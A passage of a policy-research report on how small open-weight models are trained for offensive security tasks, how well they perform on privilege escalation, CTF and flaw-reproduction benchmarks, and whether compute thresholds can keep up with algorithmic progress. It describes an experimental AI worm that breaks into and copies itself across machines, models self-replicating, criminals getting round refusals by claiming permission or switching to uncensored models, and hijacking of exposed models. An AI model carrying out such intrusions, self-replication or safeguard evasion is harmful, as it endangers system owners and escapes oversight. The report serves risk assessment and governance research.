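The scenario involves Docker, a program that runs software in isolated compartments called containers. The specialist found its access to Docker in every failed attempt and usually gained administrator rights inside a container. It then failed to extend those rights to the machine itself and spent its remaining rounds repeating actions that hadn't worked.

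Normann and colleagues suggest that the original model knew too little about Docker. The practice machines could not supply that knowledge, and practice tends to strengthen behaviour a model already has. They base the claim about practice on *Echo Chamber* (2025), whose experiments used models with up to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on mathematical text of known composition. Reinforcement learning made one style of answer from that text dominant and suppressed the others.

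Gemma 4 31B's perfect score on this scenario, which Claude Opus 4.7 matched, fits this explanation. But Gemma differs from the Vienna model in its developer and training text as well as its size, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference in scores.

One scenario with ten attempts is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and five environments, including a shopping website, a simulated household and a crafting game. They trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. Training in the household raised the smaller model's success rate there from 13.2% to 91.8%. In environments the models hadn't trained in, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one.

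Training in one environment sometimes hurt performance in another. One environment listed the available actions at every step, and the 7-billion-parameter model came to rely on the list. Its score on the shopping website, which has no such list, dropped from 28.6% to 10.3%.

The specialist's 93.3% score combines 11 scenarios that it solved every time with one, Docker, that it mostly failed, so the score depends heavily on how many unfamiliar weaknesses the test contains. If three of the 12 scenarios had been unfamiliar and had gone as badly as Docker, the score would have been 80%, about the same as Gemma's.

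Someone who wanted to close the Docker gap could write an eleventh generator. Xi and colleagues found that training in several environments, one after another or mixed together, gave good results in all of them with little forgetting. But a developer has to know about a weakness to generate examples of it, so this method is better suited to spreading known techniques than to finding new ones.

### Why further practice made the model worse

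Normann and colleagues continued training the model for 1,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps on their second set of machines. Its success on those machines rose at first and then fell, whichever reward they used.

| Reward | Best success on new machines | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| Success, with a bonus for using few rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Success, with a bonus for using little time | 90% | 87% |
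| Success, with both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Meanwhile, success on the training machines stayed high. This is overfitting, in which the model keeps adapting to peculiarities of its practice tasks that don't hold elsewhere. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where success on the practice problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% while success on separate problems levelled off at around 72%. By then, most of the training was on problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts.

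Some of the decline in the Vienna figures is probably due to chance. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so a drop from 90% to 87% means little, and picking the best of ten noisy measurements makes the peak look slightly too high. The drop from 90% to 75% is too large to dismiss as chance.

That drop occurred with the bonus for using few rounds. The bonus was meant to encourage efficiency, but the model learned to finish sooner by trying familiar attacks before it had evidence that the machine was vulnerable to them. These guesses worked on the practice machines, which all came from the same ten generators, but worked less well on machines with different details. The bonus for using little time counted each command separately, so guessing in bulk was less rewarding.

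The researchers used the time bonus and kept the version of the model from step 300. More computation would have made their specialist worse, at least with this set of tasks.

More varied training environments may allow practice to continue for longer. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that adding more kinds of environment improved an 8-billion-parameter model's programming and reduced overfitting on easy problems. The model trained on 20,000 generated problems of four kinds did better on unrelated maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. A wider range of generated tasks could help someone training a specialist more than extra chips would.

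### Simulated tools and users

The Vienna group had real Linux systems to practise on and an exact check for success. Many other tasks have neither. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SynthAgent, a system that uses language models to invent the tasks and simulate everything the model in training interacts with.

Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, uses a short description of a person to generate a task that person might need done, along with descriptions of software tools for doing it. There is no working software behind these descriptions. The system then rewrites the request to leave out important details, so that the model in training has to ask for them. This produced 15,096 tasks with about four tools each.

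During training, a smaller language model simulates both the user and the tools. It keeps a record of earlier tool calls for each task and gives the same answer when a call is repeated. Without this record, identical actions could bring different results and rewards, and training would partly reinforce actions that were only lucky.

No hidden file can prove that the model has done such a task well. Another language model therefore marks each attempt against a list drawn up for the task. If *S* is the share of intermediate goals that the model reached and *Q* is the share of necessary questions that it asked the user, the reward is:

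- (*S* + *Q*) / 2 if the model did nothing forbidden
- 0 if it did

In one example, the task is to produce a family newsletter for an elderly person. The list has seven goals and five necessary questions, and it forbids transcribing a voice message before confirming that it lasts 90 seconds or less. Unlike the Vienna reward, a reward like this gives credit for unfinished work, but it depends on the marker's judgement. Lyu and colleagues found that the marker scored the same attempts more consistently as training went on, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

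They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in this way and tested them on two public benchmarks from other researchers, covering work such as airline bookings, shop returns and telephone faults. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% and the 14-billion-parameter model 46.3%. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, averaged 36.0%, and the 235-billion-parameter model that had generated the tasks averaged 49.7%. The benchmarks are also simulations, but they check results exactly, so the models had not merely learned to satisfy a lenient grader.

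The training also included about 4,000 maths and search problems, but these account for only part of the gain. Trained on those problems alone, the smaller model solved 38.2% of the retail tasks, compared with 57.2% when it also practised on the generated tasks. Leaving the requests fully detailed removed almost all the benefit of the generated tasks, because the model could succeed by following the instructions step by step.

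Lyu and colleagues skipped imitation and went straight to practice because their starting models could already use tools reliably. When they tested imitation as an alternative, with the same number of tasks, it helped much less than practice. In the Vienna study, imitation produced more of the gain than practice did. The two results are compatible if imitation is most useful for teaching a model a method it lacks, and practice for making it reliable at a method it can already use.

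### Which skills suit this kind of training

The first requirement is an automatic check that takes little compute, because practice involves many thousands of attempts, too many for people to grade. Normann and colleagues name two other security tasks that meet this requirement: reproducing a software crash and confirming that a repair works. For both, a program can run the software and check the result. The check must also be hard to pass without doing the task, because training will strengthen any shortcut that earns the reward.

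The task must also be easy to reset. The Vienna model could attack eight identical copies of a machine and start afresh each time, which made it possible to compare the attempts. An intruder in a real organisation's network can't do this, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders or change the system. A model can practise such a task only in a simulation, and the skill may not carry over if the simulation leaves out something important. Li and colleagues found that researchers have established ways to check whether a generated environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure how closely it resembles the real one.

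Finally, the starting model has to succeed occasionally, or come close enough to earn partial credit. Imitation can help it reach that point if a capable teacher is available and the model has enough background knowledge to learn from the examples. Better small open-weight models make this requirement easier to meet, even if the training method stays the same.

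## What trained open-weight models can do, and what separates this from a real attack

The Vienna specialist performs one stage of an attack, on machines with known kinds of weakness. Other groups have trained open-weight models on a wider range of security tasks, and by September 2026 one small model could reproduce almost two-thirds of the flaws in a large benchmark of real software. An attack on a defended organisation also involves getting in, coping with unfamiliar systems, completing a long series of steps, avoiding detection and choosing a worthwhile target. There is much less evidence that small models can do these things.

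### Training on security contests

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), competitors try to find a secret string, called the flag, by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or working out what a suspicious file does. Software can check the flag, which makes these contests convenient for training and testing models. Many competitors also publish how they solved a challenge.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 6,188 of these accounts into training material without running any of the vulnerable systems. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324, a large open-weight model, played a contestant who had seen only the challenge. A second copy simulated the computer. It had the published solution, invented plausible output for each command, and gave a hint when the contestant went badly off track. The researchers kept only exchanges that ended with the right flag, and trained their models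 on 9,464 of them.

They then tested the models on 323 real challenges from three benchmarks. Qwen3 32B improved from 22.0% to 33.4%, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 13.3% to 23.2%, slightly above the untrained 32B model. Most of the successes came on challenges for high-school students, where the 32B model scored 82.4% after training. It scored 13.5% on university-level challenges and 17.5% (7 out of 40) on professional ones.

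*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same researchers, used working systems. Their program sets up each of 658 challenges from a public teaching archive in about half a second, a job that can take an expert an hour. Larger models attempted the challenges, and the researchers trained on just 486 of the successful attempts. The 32B model reached 31.9% on the same three benchmarks, a result the researchers compared with those of DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gain was 9.9 points.

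Cyber-Zero used about 19 times as many records and scored 1.5 points higher. This suggests that a model learns more from a record of a real system than from a simulated record, although the two projects also used different challenges and teacher models.

Newer models have surpassed the ones in these comparisons. On the university-level benchmark, Qwen3.6 35B, a small model from 2026, scores 21.3% with no security training, compared with 13.5% for the trained Cyber-Zero model. The software around the two models differed, but about a year of general progress seems to have raised scores more than the specialized training did.

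### Reproducing flaws in real software

CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, is closer to real security work. As *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model receives a program's source code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. An input that crashes both doesn't count, because it has probably hit some other problem.

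Yang and colleagues trained a model with 397 billion parameters on recorded attempts at similar tasks. With an hour for each task, training raised its CyberGym score from 29.6% to 58.1%. Two larger general models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, scored 43.3% and 51.7% under the same conditions. The trained model is far too big for a consumer graphics card, but a month later a team of seven published results for much smaller models.

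In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on 164,269 recorded attempts at coding, security and hardware tasks, many of them made by stronger models. The models learned only by imitating these attempts, with no practice stage.

| Model | CyberGym score before special training | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 54.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 9.8% | 51.3% |
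| Qwen3.5 122B | 29.1% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (large, open-weight) | 70.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (large, open-weight) | 80.6% | – |
| Kimi K3 (large, open-weight) | 82.9% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 83.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber (closed) | 85.6% | – |

The team ran the open-weight models itself, with the same software. The scores for the two closed models come from their developers, so comparisons with those models are rougher.

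The 27B model's 63.24% put it tenth on the benchmark's public ranking, but only 8.7 points of that came from the special training. Before training, it already outscored the other two specialists. Its result mainly shows how good freely available small models had become. The 35B model, which gained 41.5 points, is a better example of what training can do.

After training, the 35B model also needed fewer attempts. On a sample of 200 tasks, it submitted more than one answer for 49 tasks before training and for 7 afterwards. The researchers report that it had learned to work out a suitable input in advance, whereas the original model often submitted guesses and used the results to search. This would help an attacker, because failed attempts can attract attention.

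Both models count as small, though 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at ordinary precision. A user would have to compress the model to run it on a consumer card with 32 gigabytes, which would probably make it somewhat less accurate.

A score also depends on the software around the model. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) reports that better software and guidance raised the scores of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from 8% to 67% on Linux privilege escalation. This matched GPT-4o's score with the same guidance. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 83%.

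*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that studies in this field commonly find that small specialist models can match much larger general ones. Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In one example, training on 1,000 worked solutions more than doubled Qwen3 32B's score on a penetration-testing benchmark, to 72.7%. But the larger models in these comparisons are often old. In another example, a 7B specialist beats Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024.

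### What a high score leaves out

Contests and benchmarks are easier than real attacks in several ways. Every challenge has a solution, and the model can rely on that. Somebody else has chosen the target and defined success. A failed attempt has no consequence except lost time.

CyberGym also gives the model a description of the flaw, so it measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, not whether it can find a new one. An attacker can interrupt a service by crashing a program, but to steal data or take over the machine, they usually have to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

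Another benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets along that path. It has five tiers, from running the vulnerable code at all to taking full control, and none of the three Feyospace models reached either of the top two. The team then trained a different model, with 125 billion parameters, specifically on developing exploits. Its best result before training was the second-lowest tier, and after training it reached the middle tier in two cases. Training can apparently improve ExploitBench results too, but so far by much less than it improves CyberGym scores.

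### Getting in

Normann and colleagues never had their model break in from outside. CTF challenges may involve breaking into a single program, but they don't involve finding a way into an organisation.

Two studies of attacks over a network come closer to a real attack. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026), a small model running on ordinary hardware, with no cloud service or human operator, gained root access on services with real vulnerabilities. A separate control program gave the model information about the targets, already ranked, so it could skip much of the searching.

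*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and system owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. This worm used an open-weight model from 2025 to devise an attack for each machine. The model had no special training and ran on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as a consumer card has. The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, after seven days it had taken full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

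Modest open-weight models can therefore break into machines with known flaws, if they have enough supporting software. But the worm started from a machine already inside the network, and every machine had at least one planted flaw. None of the trained specialist models described above has had to get past an organisation's outer defences. This may offer little protection, because attackers have other ways in, such as stolen passwords.

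### Unfamiliar systems

The Vienna model mostly failed on the one kind of weakness missing from its training. *Feyospace-v1* gives another reason to doubt that skills carry over to tasks a model wasn't trained on. Two teams had further trained the same 35-billion-parameter model, largely for programming. The original model scored 19.7% on a CTF benchmark, while one team's version scored 23.4% and the other's only 4.8%.

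The worm read published security notices during the attack and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. A model can therefore exploit a flaw it didn't learn about in training if it can find and understand a description of it. This works only for flaws that someone has already described, but many organisations take weeks or months to repair those.

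How well these models find unknown flaws is harder to judge. The security company AISLE showed eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, the part of the FreeBSD operating system in which Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's Fort, reports that all eight, including one with 20 billion parameters, recognised the flaw. But when Fort showed six of them the repaired code, three times each, only one consistently accepted it as safe. The 20B model reported a flaw every time.

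Fort had also chosen the relevant code for the models and told them how it was used. A critic made this objection in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, and Fort concedes in his article that the test doesn't show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw by themselves. To search a whole operating system, a small model would need other software to pick out promising code and discard many false alarms, and none of this evidence shows a small specialist doing that alone.

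### Long chains of actions

Even a reliable specialist model would struggle to complete a long attack if one failure ended it. Suppose it succeeded at each step 93.3% of the time, the Vienna model's average on its test. It would complete ten steps in a row about half the time, and 32 steps about 11% of the time. If it could try each step twice, with the same chance of success on the second try, it would complete all 32 about 87% of the time. A second try helps less when the model lacks the necessary knowledge, as the Vienna model did with Docker.

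Planning is another difficulty. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, and Claude Opus 4.8 on three public practice machines. Kimi solved the easiest machine in all five attempts. On the other two it stalled after 7 to 9 of the 14 steps, while Claude completed every step in every run.

In the stalled runs, Kimi often had the information it needed but didn't use it. In one, it came across the password without recognising it and spent about ten rounds guessing others. Where the researchers tried adding a record of earlier findings to the software, it didn't improve either model's results. They suspect that planning limits these systems more than memory does. Kimi ran in older software than Claude, though, which may explain some of the gap between them.

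In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by more on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. All the open-weight models in these two comparisons were large. It would be surprising if a 4-billion-parameter specialist planned better than they did.

Software can do part of the planning instead. The worm's software divided each attack into short stages, checked that one had succeeded before starting the next, and made the model abandon an approach after repeated failures. With that help, an easily confused model many times completed an attack from first contact to full control. The specialists haven't had a comparable test.

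### Active defenders

Nobody was monitoring the Vienna machines or the worm's network. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for triggering an alert. The model therefore didn't need to avoid detection in any of these tests.

Defenders matter most because they can stop an attacker from trying again. A security team that notices the first failed attempt may lock the account or disconnect the machine, in which case the 11% in the earlier example is a better guide than the 87%. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so their results don't show how easily a defended network would have caught it. These studies didn't test whether the specialists can work unnoticed.

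Someone could put simulated defenders into the practice environment, but real ones use many different products and change their methods after an attack.

### Choosing a target

The researchers chose the target in all of these tests. Real attackers have to decide which organisations are worth attacking, what they can steal or disrupt there, and how to profit from it. The worm attacked whatever it could reach, so it didn't have to make these decisions.

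There is no evidence here that a specialist model can make such choices, but a person can make them easily. The lack of this skill would limit a fully autonomous system but would hardly matter to a criminal who already has a victim in mind.

### Teams of small models

Several models working together might make up for the weaknesses of one. The worm's copies divided the targets among themselves, shared passwords, and provided computing power to copies on weaker machines. Guan and colleagues write that a single copy's attacks were fragile, and that the worm succeeded because other copies kept returning to difficult machines. They do not report how a lone copy would have done in the same network.

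Evidence that teams of agents outperform single agents is mixed. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) reports that single agents often took sensible steps without an overall plan, and that teams with a dedicated planner solved web-security challenges more systematically. But in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), most single agents did about as well as the best teams on easy challenges. Neither study focuses on small models.

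Copies of one model also share its gaps, so ten copies of the Vienna specialist would have no more knowledge of Docker than one. A team of specialists, each trained on a different stage of an attack, would cover more of the attack, but something would have to choose the right specialist for each situation. That is a planning task, probably for a larger model, a person or carefully written software. None of these studies built such a team.

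### What attackers were using in 2026

The published cases from 2026 mostly involve general models, often ones that run on a company's servers. The security group Cisco Talos collected records of criminals' conversations with AI tools, which the tools had saved on the criminals' computers. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that the models usually complied when a user simply claimed to have permission. One user whose model refused switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. The results depended heavily on the user's skill. Beginners made malicious programs that barely worked and couldn't improve them, while experts built sophisticated ones.

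An intrusion in June 2026 shows how a narrow tool can fit into an attack that a person directs. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the attacker logged in with stolen credentials, ran an AI-written script to map the organisation's users and computers, and extracted the data with ordinary cloud tools. AI contributed only the mapping script, and the report doesn't identify the model that wrote it.

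Other attackers have built AI into their malware. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* describes a program that queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and keeps working if one is unavailable. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* on an AI agent that takes over other people's poorly secured models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. An attacker who can hijack models this way has less need for one that fits on their own graphics card.

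None of these reports identifies a small open-weight model trained specifically for attacks, but this is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. Talos could study its cases because cloud-based tools leave records, whereas someone running a private model can choose software that keeps none.

### How far the evidence supports concern

A person who already has access to a network could use a specialist like the Vienna model today to save time, and perhaps to do something they don't know how to do. The specialist fails at getting in, planning and choosing a target, but the person would handle these. Specialists could be used in the same way for any single stage of an attack for which someone can generate practice tasks, and software can link several stages together.

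Attackers already have free conventional tools for exploiting many known weaknesses, so a specialist model adds danger only where it does better than those tools or needs less expertise. The studies here mainly compare models with other models. Large models are still better at planning and at handling a broad range of tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that open-weight models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there, but frontier models succeeded much more often on the same targets. An attacker who can get a capable general model to help may have little reason to train a small one.

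The evidence best supports the limited concern that small specialist models can make parts of an attack cheaper and more private for people who are already able to attack. The evidence that small models can carry out whole attacks on defended organisations is much weaker. It rests on the worm, which used a larger chip, planted flaws and an undefended network. Neither a compute threshold nor a test of whether a model can conduct a whole attack is likely to catch a specialist that helps with only one stage.

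### Which other dangerous skills fit the method

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), AI developers and government institutes now treat AI-enabled terrorism as a credible concern in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The training methods that work for hacking are much less suited to biology and chemistry.

Practice attempts are slower and harder to check in a laboratory than on a virtual machine. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts, and its developer can run 100 at a time. If each attempt takes five minutes on a virtual machine, the practice takes a little over eight hours. If each is a week-long laboratory experiment, it takes almost two years, and every attempt needs staff, equipment and fresh materials. Laboratory results are also harder to interpret, because an experiment can fail if the model's idea was wrong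 or if someone carried it out incorrectly. If the reward doesn't distinguish between these failures, it is a poor guide for training.

A program can quickly check some biological tasks, either by marking questions with known answers or by predicting how a molecule will behave. But training on predictions also rewards answers that the program wrongly scores highly, and only an experiment can reveal those errors. Someone with the right answer still needs the materials and practical skill to use it, whereas a model that writes a working exploit can run it at once.

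A small model can learn about biology by imitating a stronger model's written answers, which requires no laboratory during training. The security teams could discard every record in which the attack had failed, but nobody can filter thousands of untested biological procedures this way, so the small model would learn the stronger model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

Fraud falls somewhere between hacking and biology. A language model can play the victim and reply within seconds, much like SynthAgent's simulated users. But the model in training would learn to persuade the simulated victim, and the same tactics may not work on a person.

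The cybersecurity results are therefore a poor guide to when small models will become dangerous in biology. Without cheap practice, a model's biological skill probably depends more on the broad knowledge it gains in pretraining, and the amount of computation predicts that knowledge better than it predicts skill learned through practice. A compute threshold may therefore hold longer for biology than for hacking. Automated laboratories that ran experiments faster and more cheaply would weaken this protection.

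## How cheaper training moves skills below a fixed line

As training methods improve, skills that once took more computation than a compute threshold eventually take less. How soon this happens depends on how fast the methods improve, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ widely. Training an existing model on a narrow task takes so little computation that the rate hardly matters, as a count of the operations in the Vienna model shows.

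### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations needed, so they let more people afford a skill without moving it below a compute threshold.

Barnett puts the yearly reduction in computation at 3- to 60-fold. The low end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They fitted scaling laws that separate the benefit of larger training runs from that of better methods. The computation needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3- to 1.8-fold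 reduction each year.

The figure of 60 comes from a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, of the same institute as Barnett. Scher was estimating "catch-up" progress, meaning how much less computation later models need to match a capability that earlier ones have already reached, and offered 60 only as a possibility. Catch-up can be much faster than progress in basic methods because developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers. It is also more relevant to a threshold, since the worry is that someone will reproduce a known skill with little computation.

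Several other estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists the 8-month halving time alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gundlach's figure describes the cost of using models, while Ho's describes the cost of training them. Gundlach and colleagues started from the falling price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, restricted the data to open models so that competition between sellers would not distort prices, and divided out hardware improvements.

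The rate also seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. For very small runs of around 10^15 operations, all the improvements tested together reduce the computation needed by a factor of only about 7.9. The reduction is far greater at the scale of 2023's large models, and the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If progress depends on a few rare jumps like these, a yearly average is a poor guide to any particular year. Davidson (2026) similarly says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little for small runs, or even harm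 them, and help more as runs grow.

Better data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods cut it by 3.7. Together, these multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. The scores came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good.

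These studies measured text prediction, general knowledge and performance on broad benchmarks, not hacking. The compute needed to train a particular skill could fall faster or more slowly than the average.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives internal measurements of the log-perplexity of the company's models before post-training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a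 year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The curve combines larger training runs with better methods, because a model also predicts text better when its developer uses more computation. It therefore does not show that algorithmic progress is now seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the drop comes from that backlog, and the pace should slow again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

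Lasting acceleration is also possible. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. A forecast based on the past decade's average would then be far too slow.

For small specialists, the bigger limitation is that pretraining loss leaves out post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The Vienna model also practiced after pretraining, so a chart of pretraining loss would show it at the same point as the ordinary model it started from.

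### How long before a skill falls below the threshold

Suppose a skill now takes *C* operations to train, the threshold is *T*, and the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the skill takes *C* / *g*^*t* operations. Setting this equal to *T* and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*g*)

If a skill now takes 50 times the threshold compute to train, that would be 5 × 10^26 operations under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will reach the threshold in ln(50)/ln(*g*) years. That is about 3.6 years for *g* = 3 and just under one year for *g* = 60.

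| Yearly gain, *g* | *C* is 10 times *T* | *C* is 50 times *T* | *C* is 1,000 times *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Patel and Han, very small models) | 3.6 years | 6.1 years | 10.8 years |
| 3 (low end of Barnett's range) | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 (high end of Barnett's range) | 0.6 years | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

The choice of the gain, *g*, matters more than how far above the threshold a skill starts. A skill that starts at 1,000 times the threshold falls below it sooner with a gain of 60 than a skill that starts at 10 times the threshold does with a gain of 3.

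The formula treats *g* as constant, which is doubtful if progress comes in jumps or AI is speeding it up. It also assumes that *g* applies to the skill in question and to training runs of that size. *C* has to be the least computation that would produce the skill with the best current methods, but developers often use more, and nobody may know the minimum. Whoever trains the later model must also be able to obtain the better methods and data, though the largest companies keep many of theirs secret. The formula gives the date when training the skill below the threshold becomes possible, but someone must also choose to do it.

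Regulators may also move the threshold, and they face pressure both to raise and to lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes the EU's threshold mainly for staying fixed while the computation used for frontier models doubles about every six months. It cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would keep the number of covered models manageable. By the formula, at threefold annual progress, this tenfold increase would let a skill fall below the threshold ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, years sooner. In the example above, the time would drop from 3.6 years to about 1.5.

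To keep pace with progress, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by *g* every year. With *g* = 3, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years, below the 10^23 at which the European Commission now starts to treat a model as general-purpose. With *g* = 60, it would fall below that level in a little over a year. Ansari notes that the EU's Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

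Restricting computation more tightly would not necessarily slow the progress either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of two leading open models. Researchers could still have developed about half of them with only the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Nine took a negligible number of operations to test because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The figures come from published experiments and leave out failed ones, so the real research used more computation. But researchers working under a limit would probably have used it more efficiently.

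### Why new dangers may still appear above the threshold

The main reply to this worry is *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown. They distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets more performance from the same budget. Because the largest developers benefit too, they can stay ahead and will tend to discover new capabilities first.

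Suppose one developer can train with 10^27 operations and another with 10^24. If *g* is 3 and neither budget changes, the smaller developer needs 6.3 years to match what the larger one can do now. By then, the larger developer can do what would take about 10^30 operations with today's methods, so it still has a thousandfold advantage. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 covers the larger developer throughout. If some dangerous ability emerges only at the frontier, the law applies to the first company that could produce it.

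Innovations that help large training runs most would strengthen this argument, since they widen the gap. When small developers catch up by training on a stronger model's answers, the argument weakens because their costs fall faster than those of large developers.

The argument supports using a threshold for early warning. It works best when the danger depends on broad ability, the leading developers are under the law's jurisdiction, and their tests can detect the danger. The government can then prepare before smaller developers catch up, for instance by repairing vulnerable systems. The warning time depends on *g*. For the two developers above, it is 6.3 years at a gain of 3 but only 1.7 years at a gain of 60, even though the larger company stays ahead in both cases.

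A threshold meant to ensure that someone examines every dangerous model has no such protection. Once a model is skilled enough to cause a particular harm, better frontier performance may add little to that harm, while wider access multiplies the number of people who can cause it. The Vienna test has this kind of ceiling because Claude Opus 4.7 already succeeded in every attempt. Further progress by the largest developers can't restore their lead on it, and the specialist has closed most of the gap.

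The largest developer may not be first to every dangerous skill. Where a skill depends more on specialised practice than on general ability, a small group that builds the right practice tasks could get there before a company with a thousand times its budget that never tried. As a modest example, the Vienna specialist started faster than Claude within the first five rounds. Pilz and his co-authors wrote about models trained with large amounts of computation, and their argument is weaker where computation is not the scarce resource.

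### Counting the operations in a specialist

Someone else did most of the specialist's training computation, and the Vienna group added a tiny part. Both parts are easy to estimate.

The starting model was Qwen3 4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which reports training the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the pretraining took:

6 × (4 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations

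This estimate assumes the 4-billion-parameter version saw all of the text. It leaves out Alibaba's post-training, which would have needed more than ten times as much computation as pretraining to bring the total to 10^25.

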